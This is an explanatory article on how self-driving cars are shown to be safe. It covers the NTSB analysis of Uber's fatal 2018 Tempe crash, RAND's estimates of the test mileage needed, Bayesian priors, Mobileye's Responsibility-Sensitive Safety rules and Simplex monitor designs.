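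The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road, because it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing when they were away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still predict a crossing from someone's movements if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

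That exception may have helped to hide the gap. The software might well have coped with an ordinary jaywalker whom it recognized at once and kept recognizing. At a press event in Tempe in 2017, Uber's safety drivers praised the car for detecting jaywalkers in the dark before they did. A person pushing a bicycle was harder to classify, and the software had no other way to tell that she was crossing.

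### The delay before hard braking

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had recognized the emergency. Uber had programmed it not to brake hard straight away.

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or a rate of change in deceleration of more than 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed its braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, because Uber feared the car would brake violently for things that weren't there. The safety driver was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the car gave no warning when the delay began.

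After that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe, although pedestrians are much more likely to survive being hit at 20 mph than at 40.

Removing the delay alone would have helped little. If deceleration can increase by only 5 metres per second cubed, it takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. The software had missed most of its chance to brake in time during the previous four seconds, when it repeatedly failed to predict that Herzberg would cross.

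### The brakes that Uber had switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. This system worked when a person was driving but was switched off when Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo had two reasons for this. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system might misinterpret the other's signals, and the brakes had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. Uber and Volvo had solved both problems by the time testing resumed nine months after the crash.

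Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 versions of the crash in which Herzberg walked at slightly different speeds and angles. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 versions the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo was assessing its own product, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about the top of the speed range in which the system was meant to handle pedestrians. But a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organization, supports the general result. Thatcham recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a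 layer of protection without fully replacing it, and that in some respects its experimental software was worse at avoiding collisions than the ordinary equipment it had displaced.

### The safety driver

With Volvo's system off and Uber's own braking restricted, the last protection was the woman behind the wheel. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. On the same stretch of road one lap earlier, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

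The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The safety driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

But the NTSB also blamed Uber for relying on her as it did. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as its failures become rarer. Research in aviation and other industries had documented this problem, known as *automation complacency*, long before 2018. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Automation complacency is a problem for anyone who wants to learn from millions of road miles, because the human safeguard weakens as the software improves.

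Uber had cameras facing its safety drivers but seldom checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules, dismissed nine and retrained the others, so it had little reason to think the problem was rare. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at recordings of the Tempe safety driver before the crash.

The investigators traced these failures to how Uber managed safety. Uber had a technical team for system safety, but no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to assessing the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who had no experience of safety management, also did that job. Besides the safety driver's inattention, the NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing causes. Tests found methamphetamine in Herzberg's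 blood, which might have impaired her judgement.

### A foreseeable condition that the design left out

The NTSB's evidence suggests that Uber could have foreseen the situation in Tempe, a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and included it in its tests. Pedestrians often cross this way, and Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they had met jaywalkers while testing. Uber trained its drivers to expect jaywalkers and used motorized dummies for practice, but it had not properly provided for them in its software.

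The location also suggested that pedestrians might cross there. The central reservation had signs against crossing and a decorative brick layout that looked like a path. In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians in one day along about 500 feet of the road, though an event nearby had probably raised the number. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that nearly three-quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States happened in the dark, and over 70% between junctions, away from crosswalks. He called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

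It was therefore foreseeable that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, and Uber failed to cover that case. Its designers hadn't included crossing there among the goals that the software could assign to a pedestrian, and its testing hadn't exposed the omission before somebody died. Under ISO 21448, this scenario should have been classed as "known".

This also weakens the argument for finding problems on the road. Road testing had shown Uber's employees that people jaywalk in Tempe. But Templeton's argument depends on a company turning what its drivers see into requirements for the software, then testing whether the software meets them. Without that step, Uber's drivers might have seen many more jaywalkers over another 50,000 laps, and the crash might still have happened.

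Adding "jaywalker" to a test list might not have revealed the fault either, because a plain dummy that the software recognized throughout might have crossed safely. The test needed someone who was hard to classify, such as a person pushing a bicycle. Ideally, it would also have checked whether the path the software predicted for that person stayed sensible when the classification changed. Thatcham's recreation shows that testers could stage the physical part of such a test without putting anybody at risk.

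### Who bore the risk

Finding a fault in simulation uses computing time, and finding one on a track may destroy a dummy. The fault on Mill Avenue came to light when a test car killed a woman who had not agreed to take part in a test and probably didn't know that one was under way. Safety drivers are trained and paid, but other road users are not, and they can't tell whether the person behind the wheel is watching the road.

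The NTSB accepted that experimental software will make mistakes, and did not conclude that developers should stay off public roads. It argued that the danger to the public depends on how many other layers of protection can catch those mistakes. Uber had removed or weakened several layers: Volvo's emergency braking, Uber's own hard braking and the second employee. Each decision had a practical reason, but together they left one person to prevent a crash, and Uber rarely checked what that person was doing.

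One can accept Templeton's case for road miles and still reject Uber's way of collecting them. A car with two alert employees, working emergency brakes and a lower speed limit encounters much the same streets and surprises. It costs more per mile and may cover fewer miles, but engineers can still learn most of what they would have learned Uber's way. The argument that early deaths must be accepted for the sake of later safety is persuasive only for risks that a developer can't cheaply avoid, and it is hard to count Uber's among them.

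Nobody in government had checked Uber's arrangements beforehand. Arizona didn't require a company to apply for permission if a person was in the test car. The federal regulator, NHTSA, invited developers to submit safety reports but neither required nor evaluated them. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate the reports. It also recommended that Arizona let developers test only after they had explained how they would manage crashes and inattentive safety drivers.

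### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test a week later, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May. Uber also commissioned an outside review of its safety culture and released it in November 2018 with a report called *A Principled Approach to Safety*, according to the Eno Center for Transportation (2018). AASHTO Journal's *Uber Issues Safety Report in Hopes of Restarting Driverless Vehicle Testing* describes the 70-page report as part of an effort to win approval to return to the road.

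Uber resumed self-driving tests on public roads on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop near its headquarters in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. After the crash, Pennsylvania had issued new guidance that required permit applicants to test in simulation and on closed courses first, and Uber had obtained a permit. Each car again had two employees, and a new camera sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the safety driver looked away for several seconds.

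The software had changed as well:

- It kept an object's tracking history when the classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer waited a second before braking in an emergency, and it would brake hard even if that could only soften the impact.
- It could increase its deceleration four times as fast as before.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while Uber's software was driving.

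Uber reran the crash in simulation with the new software. The software recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and correctly predicted her path. It started braking more than four seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the crash. This is good evidence that the engineers had fixed the fault, but it covers only the one crash they already knew about. Uber also told the NTSB that removing the one-second delay had not led to more false alarms. By then, however, it was testing only at 25 mph, so this was weak evidence of how the software would behave at 45 mph.

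Uber also began work on a safety case. In slides for the *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop* (2019), Steve Kenner, its director of product safety engineering, said the case would have to show that the cars were proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Uber published the framework later that year, so outsiders could see which claims it thought it had to support. The claims would still need evidence. Before Tempe, for example, a claim that the software could predict where pedestrians would go would have needed test results for people outside crosswalks, and looking for them might have exposed the gap.

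Uber told the NTSB that a full safety management system would take four to five years to put in place, with completion expected by 2024. In December 2020, before finishing this work, it agreed to sell the Advanced Technologies Group to Aurora.

Uber now sells rides in driverless cars that other companies develop. It began offering Waymo's cars through its app in Phoenix in 2023, and in Austin and Atlanta in 2025. In Austin and Atlanta, the companies agreed that Uber would look after the fleet, including cleaning and repairs. Under the same agreement, Waymo remained responsible for testing and operating the driving system, so Uber customers who ride in these cars rely on Waymo's tests.

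## Why critics hold that test driving cannot prove safety

Uber's cars had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times without any warning of the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. Critics of test driving do not find this surprising, because road deaths are so rare per mile that a company can test its cars for years without learning much about how often they will kill someone.

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, and Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about one death every 92 million miles. In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used this rate to calculate how far a test fleet would have to drive to show that its own death rate is lower.

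### How many miles without a death

The easiest test to pass allows no deaths at all. Suppose that deaths occur at an average rate of λ per mile, and that every mile carries the same risk whatever happened on the others. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, gives the probability that the fleet drives *n* miles without a death:

*P(no deaths) = e^(−λn)*

Now take a car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver. Over 92 million miles, the expected number of deaths is one, so the probability of having none is e^(−1), or 37%. A clean record over that distance is weak evidence, because a car no better than a human would achieve it by luck more than a third of the time. Over 184 million miles, luck produces a clean record 14% of the time. To get this down to 5%, which statisticians call 95% confidence, the fleet must drive far enough that e^(−λn)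 = 0.05. Solving for *n* gives:

*n = ln(20) ÷ λ = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles*

Kalra and Paddock get the same answer from the binomial distribution, which treats each mile as a separate trial. They imagine 100 test cars that drive day and night, all year, at an average of 25 mph. Those cars would cover 100 × 25 × 8,760 = 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously from 2009 to 2015, less than half of one per cent of that distance.

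The required distance depends on the confidence level, and 95% is a convention. With 50% confidence, which Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes accepts for components, the distance falls to 64 million miles. With 99%, it rises to 422 million. ISO 21448 contains the same formula in a worked example about automatic emergency braking. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) say in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that the standard sets no required confidence level, and they warn that lowering the level without a good reason could look like negligence.

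A car twice as safe as a human driver would also probably fail the test. A car exactly as safe as a human has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car must be more than four times as safe to have an even chance (2.996 ÷ 0.693 = 4.3).

The developer also cannot keep driving after a death until the average looks better. Betschinske and colleagues explain that this gives a bad car extra chances to pass by luck, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Testers can allow for a death if they decide to in advance, but the test must then cover more miles. By the same Poisson calculation, a test that permits one death takes 435 million miles, and one that permits two takes 578 million.

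### Why an actual estimate takes billions of miles

A clean record puts a ceiling on the death rate and says little about how far below the ceiling the true rate lies. To estimate the rate itself, the fleet has to have enough deaths to count. The random variation in a count of *x* deaths is roughly √x, so the relative error shrinks only with the square root of the count. For 95% confidence that the estimate is within 20%:

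*1.96 ÷ √x = 0.20, so x = (1.96 ÷ 0.20)² ≈ 96 deaths*

At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would need about 400 years.

A regulator might ask a narrower question, such as whether the car is better than a human driver. Suppose that it really is 20% better, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. The test has to tell 0.872 from 1.09, and the two are close enough for chance to hide the difference. After about 5 billion miles, there is a 50% chance that the data will show the improvement with 95% confidence. For an 80% chance, the formula is:

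*n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁)]²*

Here λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ is the car's. The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of success. The result is a little over 11 billion miles. Because the gap between the two rates is squared, small improvements take far more miles to detect than large ones. A car that is 5% better than a human would have to drive 215 billion miles.

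Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculations for injuries and for crashes of any kind. The years in brackets are for the same 100 cars.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, with no events during the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
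| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| The rate is 20% better than the human rate, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The distance needed to show that a car causes fewer deaths is even greater on roads where fatal crashes are rare. In 2012, German police recorded 3,375 fatal crashes over 709 billion km of driving, or one per 210 million km. On German motorways the average was one per 662 million km. Suppose a driverless car is about twice as safe as the people who drive on motorways, and the testers will accept up to five fatal crashes. To have roughly an even chance of passing, the car must drive about ten times the average distance between fatal crashes, or 6.6 billion km (4.1 billion miles). A developer who relies on mileage alone therefore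 needs about three times as much on motorways as on German roads in general, even though motorways are in many ways simpler to drive on than city streets.

### What the calculation assumes

Kalra and Paddock consider their figures optimistic. They treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer in a crash. If it keeps falling, a self-driving car will have to beat a lower rate by the end of the test. That rate also covers every kind of vehicle, including motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile. Leaving motorcycles out would lower the human rate and lengthen the test.

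The benchmark also covers every kind of road, because the report is about cars that can drive anywhere a person can. A service limited to part of one city should be compared with the human death rate per mile on those streets. The test distances are inversely proportional to that rate, so they double if it is half the national average.

The formula also requires every mile to carry the same risk. A fleet that drives mostly in dry weather can build up an excellent record that provides little evidence of its safety in rain. The formula also requires the car to stay the same throughout testing, but no developer would leave a car unchanged for 12 years, and each software change casts doubt on whether the earlier miles still count as evidence.

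Safety drivers also complicate the results, because one who takes over in time prevents a death that the testers would need to count. The record therefore reflects the performance of the car and driver together. Engineers can simulate what would have happened without the takeover, as Waymo does, but the result then depends partly on the simulator. Removing the safety driver gives data on the car alone, but it exposes the public to the car before the test has shown that it is safe.

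### The cost in time, money and lives

Kalra and Paddock's time estimates assume a fleet of 100 cars, which was larger than any they knew of in 2016. If Waymo's nearly 3,900 cars drove day and night at 25 mph, they would cover 275 million miles in about four months and 11 billion in about 13 years. Waymo's cars have already driven a distance comparable to the first figure without a human driver. But they did so after Waymo had approved them for service, so those miles could not have been part of the evidence for that decision.

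A larger fleet would finish the test sooner, but the total wages would stay the same. At 25 mph, 275 million miles take 11 million hours. At an illustrative wage of $30 an hour, safety drivers would cost $330 million with one in each car and $660 million with two. Cars, repairs, insurance and engineers are extra. A rich company could pay that once, though perhaps not for every major version of its software. For the 11-billion-mile test, wages alone would come to about $14 billion with one person per car and $27 billion with two. For comparison, Mercedes-Benz drove about 36 million km (22 million miles) of tests before it released one generation of its E-Class, a car that always has a driver.

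People would also die during the test. If the car is only as safe as a human driver, 275 million miles of driving will cause three deaths on average. In the 11-billion-mile test, a car 20% better than a human would kill about 99 people. Human drivers would have killed about 124 over the same distance, so the test would save about 25 lives if the cars carried passengers who would have travelled anyway. If the cars drove empty, all 99 deaths would be additional. This is an argument for running the longest tests in ordinary service, but the public would then be using the cars before anyone had the result.

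Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety", though they call road testing essential for developing the cars. They think doubt about safety may remain whatever the method, so they do not want the cars kept off the road until it is gone. They recommend limited pilot programmes, with rules that regulators revise as results come in. Waymo follows similar reasoning when it caps the miles that a new release may drive, although it sets the cap itself. *AI vs. Human Drivers* (Schneier, 2025) cited the report's conclusion almost ten years later.

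### Counting crashes instead of deaths

One reply is to count crashes, which happen more often than deaths. Within days of the report's publication, Bishop (2016) suggested in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that the number of crashes might matter more than the number of deaths. He argued that seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them. From RAND's graph, he estimated that about a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied on the same list that the cars would have to meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and just as often.

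Bishop's figure also requires that the cars have no crashes at all. That is hard to achieve in traffic, because other people run into them. Google's cars had 11 crashes in their 1.3 million miles, though seven were too minor for California to require a report. A test that allows for some crashes is more realistic and, according to the table, would take 51 to 65 million miles. That is still far less than the distance needed to test for deaths, and within the means of a large company.

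The more serious problem is that crash rates may not predict death rates. In the United States there is one death for about every 174 reported crashes. That ratio may not hold for a machine, which doesn't get drunk or look at a phone but may fail to react at all to something it has misread. If a driverless fleet had half as many crashes as human drivers, 95 per 100 million miles, but one in 60 killed somebody, it would cause 1.58 deaths per 100 million miles. That is 45% more than human drivers cause, though the fleet would seem twice as safe to anyone who counted only crashes.

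Minor crashes do not always reveal the flaws that can lead to a fatal one. None of Uber's minor crashes before its fatal crash in Tempe showed that the software could lose track of a pedestrian's movement.

A more careful version of the reply is to count a dangerous act and then work out how often it leads to harm. ISO 21448 does this with unintended braking. In an example with invented figures, a car sometimes brakes hard for no reason, and one time in ten another car is close behind. In one in five of those cases the driver behind can't stop, and one in 50 of the resulting collisions causes a severe injury. That makes one severe injury per 2,500 false stops. If society will accept one such injury per 100 million miles, it can accept one false stop per 40,000 miles. A fleet can check that with 95% confidence by driving 120,000 miles without a false stop, while checking the injury rate directly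 would take 300 million miles.

The saving is very large, but it depends on the three fractions. If one collision in five is severe, rather than one in 50, the car will injure ten times as many people as the testers think. Betschinske and colleagues add that such fractions can depend on the system under test, so a developer can't simply reuse those from an older system. They reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving, including this one, and found that each had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. Continental, a large supplier of car parts, paid for the research and would presumably have welcomed a shorter test, so its interests don't easily explain that finding.

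### Adding what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's first test does not count any evidence from before a car's first mile. Engineers usually know a good deal by then from simulation, track tests and analysis of the design. Bayesian statistics lets them include this knowledge. They first state how likely they think various failure rates are, which is called the *prior*, and then revise it using the results of the road tests.

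The difficulty is choosing the prior. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) uses a common mathematical form in which the prior works like a driving record that the car already has. An engineer might enter the equivalent of 100 million miles and one death, then add the real miles and deaths. The method is convenient and shows how much real driving a generous prior stands in for. But it requires a complete record of imaginary driving, which hardly anyone can justify.

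Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, ask the engineers for much less than a complete prior. Their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, needs a target failure rate and the engineers' confidence that the car meets it. Countless complete priors are consistent with those two inputs, and the method picks the one that makes the car look least safe.

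In their main example, the engineers aim for a car 100 times as safe as a human driver and are 90% confident, before any road test, that they have built one. They want to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human. Imagine 1,000 car designs about which engineers could say the same. In 900 the engineers are right. The method assumes the worst about the other 100 and makes them all very slightly more dangerous than a human driver, although some might really be ten times as safe. Now each design drives 69 million miles:

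- Of the 900 good designs, about 893 have no deaths.
- Of the 100 bad designs, about 47 have no deaths, by luck.

So 940 designs have a clean record, and 893 of them (95%) are good. The engineers have reached their goal in 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million.

In general, if θ is the engineers' prior confidence, ε the target death rate and *p* the human rate, the distance without a death is very nearly:

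*n = ln[19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ] ÷ (p − ε)*

The 19 comes from the 95%, which equals odds of 19 to 1. Zhao and colleagues give the results for prior confidence of 10% and 90%, and the other rows follow from the formula.

| Confidence before road testing that the car is 100 times as safe as a human | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
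| 95% | 0 |

With a prior of about 50%, the method requires almost the same distance as RAND's. Less confident engineers have to drive further. The last row shows how much the result depends on the prior. Engineers who are already 95% confident need no road test, because they have assumed the conclusion that the test was meant to support.

The required distance depends more on how confident the engineers are than on how safe they think the car is. If they are 90% confident that it is 100 times as safe as a human driver, the distance is 69 million miles. It rises to 137 million if they are 90% confident that the car is only twice as safe, and to 273 million if they are only 50% confident that it is 100 times as safe. The basis for the 90% figure therefore deserves the most scrutiny when such a calculation is reviewed.

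Because the method gives a developer credit in advance for an extremely safe car, a death counts heavily against the car. If each of the 1,000 designs drove 69 million miles, only about seven of the good ones would have exactly one death, against about 35 of the bad ones. Confidence that a car with that record is a good one therefore drops from 95% to about 16%. The full method makes still more pessimistic assumptions and gives a lower figure. In a case with 43 deaths that Zhao and colleagues work through, the classical test requires about 5 billion miles and theirs requires 79 billion.

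### What the prior can rest on

Zhao and colleagues don't think the prior can be based on the main driving software. Engineers train much of that software on examples instead of writing out its rules, and nobody can yet prove that such software is correct. They would instead base the prior on a separate, simpler safety system that monitors the main one and can, for instance, bring the car to a safe stop. If this system uses no machine learning, engineers can check it with the methods they already use for other critical equipment. Simulation and verification of other parts of the car can also support the prior.

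The Volvo emergency braking that Uber had switched off was a separate layer of roughly this kind. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash is good evidence that a second layer helps, but it is far from enough to show that the whole car is 100 times as safe as a human driver. Such a system deals with only some kinds of crash, and it can fail in the same darkness or rain as the software it is meant to correct.

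Betschinske and colleagues are also wary of basing a prior on expert knowledge or experience with earlier vehicles. They note that there is no standard way to do so, and that even a small change to a system can make such experience unrepresentative. Until a standard exists, they recommend a prior that favours no failure rate over any other. With that prior, the Bayesian calculation requires the same test distance as the classical one.

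Zhao and colleagues accept that the method only moves the burden of proof. Engineers can use it to calculate how many miles of driving a justified prior can replace, but Zhao and colleagues say nobody has yet solved the problem of justifying a prior strong enough for the safety that people now want from driverless cars.

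## The case for proving safety by design

Zhao and colleagues showed that strong confidence in a car's safety before its first mile could shorten road testing. Supporters of safety by design think mathematics can provide part of the basis for that confidence. They argue that if testing can never finish, engineers should write down exactly what the car must not do, prove that its driving rules prevent it, and keep testing the parts that nobody can prove.

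The main example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, assume that society will want driverless cars to be 1,000 times as safe as human drivers, meaning one death per billion hours of driving. Demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and they say any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

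They don't think simulation solves the problem. A simulator might predict one driving program's crashes accurately and still be wrong about the next program, which might have some odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers one time in 100 million. If the simulated drivers aren't confused by it, the simulator will miss the resulting crashes.

### Rules for not causing a crash

RSS doesn't promise that a car will never crash. A car with traffic on all sides of it on a motorway can't stop a neighbour from swerving into it, and the only way to avoid that risk is to stay in the car park. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim instead for a car that never causes a crash and that makes up for other people's reasonable mistakes. They take this from the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care not to harm others, and turn it into five rules:

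1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't take the right of way if others haven't given it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The last rule takes priority over some traffic laws. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives the example of an object that suddenly appears ahead. The car must swerve into the next lane if it can do so without hitting something else, even if that breaks a rule about lane lines.

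"Be careful" is too vague to prove anything about, so each rule needs a mathematical version. The first rule has the simplest one.

### The safe following distance

Imagine that the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond and, in the worst case, is speeding up during that moment. Then it brakes too. The minimum safe gap is the distance the rear car needs to stop, minus the distance the front car needs:

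*d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ (2b) − u² ÷ (2B)*

If the result is negative, the formula sets the gap to zero. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, work out the gap for a range of conditions, including these:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Speed of the rear car | 25 m/s (56 mph) |
| *u* | Speed of the front car | 25 m/s |
| *ρ* | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 seconds |
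| *a* | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2.94 m/s² |
| *b* | Braking that the rear car can always achieve | 5.89 m/s² |
| *B* | Hardest braking expected of the front car | 9.81 m/s² |

During the half-second response, the rear car travels 12.9 metres and speeds up to 26.5 m/s. It then needs 59.5 metres to stop, which makes 72.4 metres in all. The front car stops in 31.9 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 72.4 − 31.9 = 40.5 metres (133 feet), or about 1.6 seconds of driving.

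Under RSS, the situation is dangerous as soon as the gap falls below *d*. The rear car must then make the *proper response*. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

The proof starts with the car at a safe gap. If the gap shrinks to *d*, the car still has just enough room to respond and brake, because the formula defines *d* as the distance needed to do so. The car then either restores a safe gap or stops without hitting anyone, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap shrinks. The car therefore never hits the one in front, however long the drive, provided the front car doesn't brake harder than *B* or roll backwards.

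Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to sideways distances, junctions and hidden road users. In the basic version, the car checks each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit, so the calculation stays manageable in heavy traffic. They also prove that no collisions would happen if every road user followed the rules.

Other researchers have checked part of this by computer. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof in KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements about systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. The proof shows that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of the road, but doesn't cover sideways movement.

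### Why Mobileye still tests the sensors

The proof assumes that the car knows where everything is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would test the sensing software on recorded drives rather than try to prove this assumption. To avoid needing a billion hours of recordings, they propose three sensing systems that use different technology, with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous.

Suppose each system overlooks a danger with probability *p* in any hour. The vote goes wrong only if at least two systems fail together. There are three possible pairs, so if the failures are independent, the probability is at most 3*p*². Two systems can also report a danger that isn't there and make the car brake hard for nothing. If each system makes this mistake with the same probability *p*, the total doubles to 6*p*². For this to be one in a billion, *p* has to be about 1.3 in 100,000, or one mistake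 of each kind in roughly 77,000 hours. Each system therefore needs roughly 100,000 hours of testing. At 30 mph, that is 3 million miles, compared with 30 billion for testing the whole system at once.

This saving depends on the systems failing independently, or nearly so. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for overlap by multiplying the result by a factor *c*. If two systems fail together 100 times as often as independence implies, the car makes up to 100 times as many dangerous mistakes. They argue from physics that the overlap is small. Bad weather impairs cameras, but radar still works in it. Irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects in it, while lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there.

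That is plausible but hard to confirm. To measure *c* directly, testers would have to wait for two systems to fail together, which is supposed to happen about once in a billion hours. Part of the burden of testing for very rare events therefore remains, some of it as the need for an engineering argument about why sensors fail.

### A small program that overrules a large one

A developer can build only part of the driving software around provable rules, keeping a complex program that nobody can verify and adding a simple one that engineers can. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, called *Simplex*. A high-performance controller normally drives, a simple controller can get the car out of danger, and a monitor determines when to switch between them.

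RSS fits this arrangement well. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), the monitor hands control to the simple controller, which makes the proper response, when the car breaks an RSS condition such as the minimum gap. The main program takes over again once the car is comfortably within the limit. It can be as complicated as the developer likes, because the proof doesn't depend on how it works.

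The monitor still needs a reliable way to detect what is on the road. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, gives it a lidar detector that uses geometry and no machine learning. Engineers can prove that this detector will find any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. To use invented figures, detection might be guaranteed for anything taller than 0.6 metres at 50 metres, but for a person lying in the road, perhaps 0.3 metres high, only at 20 metres. The car must then drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is guaranteed.

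This detector checks only whether an obstacle exists and doesn't classify it. That would have removed one of the faults in Uber's software, which lost track of Elaine Herzberg's movement whenever it reclassified her. But that might not have saved her. By the time she entered the car's lane, it was too late to stop, so a monitor would also have had to predict that she would keep walking.

Perception Simplex can intervene only by stopping the car, which makes the ride hesitant. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the two programs cooperate. When the main program proposes an unsafe plan, the monitor reports which limit the plan breaks and allows another attempt, taking over only if the new plan also fails. The monitor can also use the main program's lane detection. Safety standards normally forbid a verified component from relying on machine learning, but the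 paper derives conditions under which the original guarantee still holds.

The car's actions can be proved to always stay within the safety limits. The proof assumes that the monitor never approves an unsafe action, always has a safe action available, and is operating in the conditions it was designed for.

The second assumption is hard to meet in traffic, because stopping isn't always safe. Cho and Behl (2020), in *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to look for ways to make Baidu's Apollo driving software fail in simulation. The program learned to create dense fog, in which Apollo couldn't read the traffic lights and stopped in the middle of its drive. Cho and Behl thought stopping was logical but noted that moving vehicles might hit the stopped car.

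A monitor's success also depends on which mistakes the main program makes. Zhao and colleagues point out that a new version of the main program may produce a different mix of dangerous situations. The monitor's proof still holds for the situations it covers, but the monitor's past success rate may no longer be a good estimate of how often it will succeed.

### Verifying a driving network in 2026

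Monitors are attractive partly because nobody can yet verify the main program. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) says that realistic learned systems still cannot be completely verified. Researchers have verified much smaller ones.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained four small neural networks to steer a simulated car by camera, two for a highway and two for an arterial road with tighter corners. On each road, one network learned only in clear conditions and the other also learned in fog, at night and in low sun. The networks only steered, while other software kept the car at 20 mph. The car failed if it strayed more than 2.19 feet from the centre of its lane.

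The researchers took two images at each of many points along the road, one clear and one in, say, full fog, and blended them to represent every strength of fog in between. They then used *bound propagation*, which passes a range of inputs through the network at once and calculates limits that the steering can't exceed. If those limits, averaged along the road, would keep the car in its lane, the network is safe for every strength of fog in the range. The calculation takes a few minutes, whereas testing ten strengths at each of the 133 points on the arterial road, in every combination, would take 10¹³³ drives.

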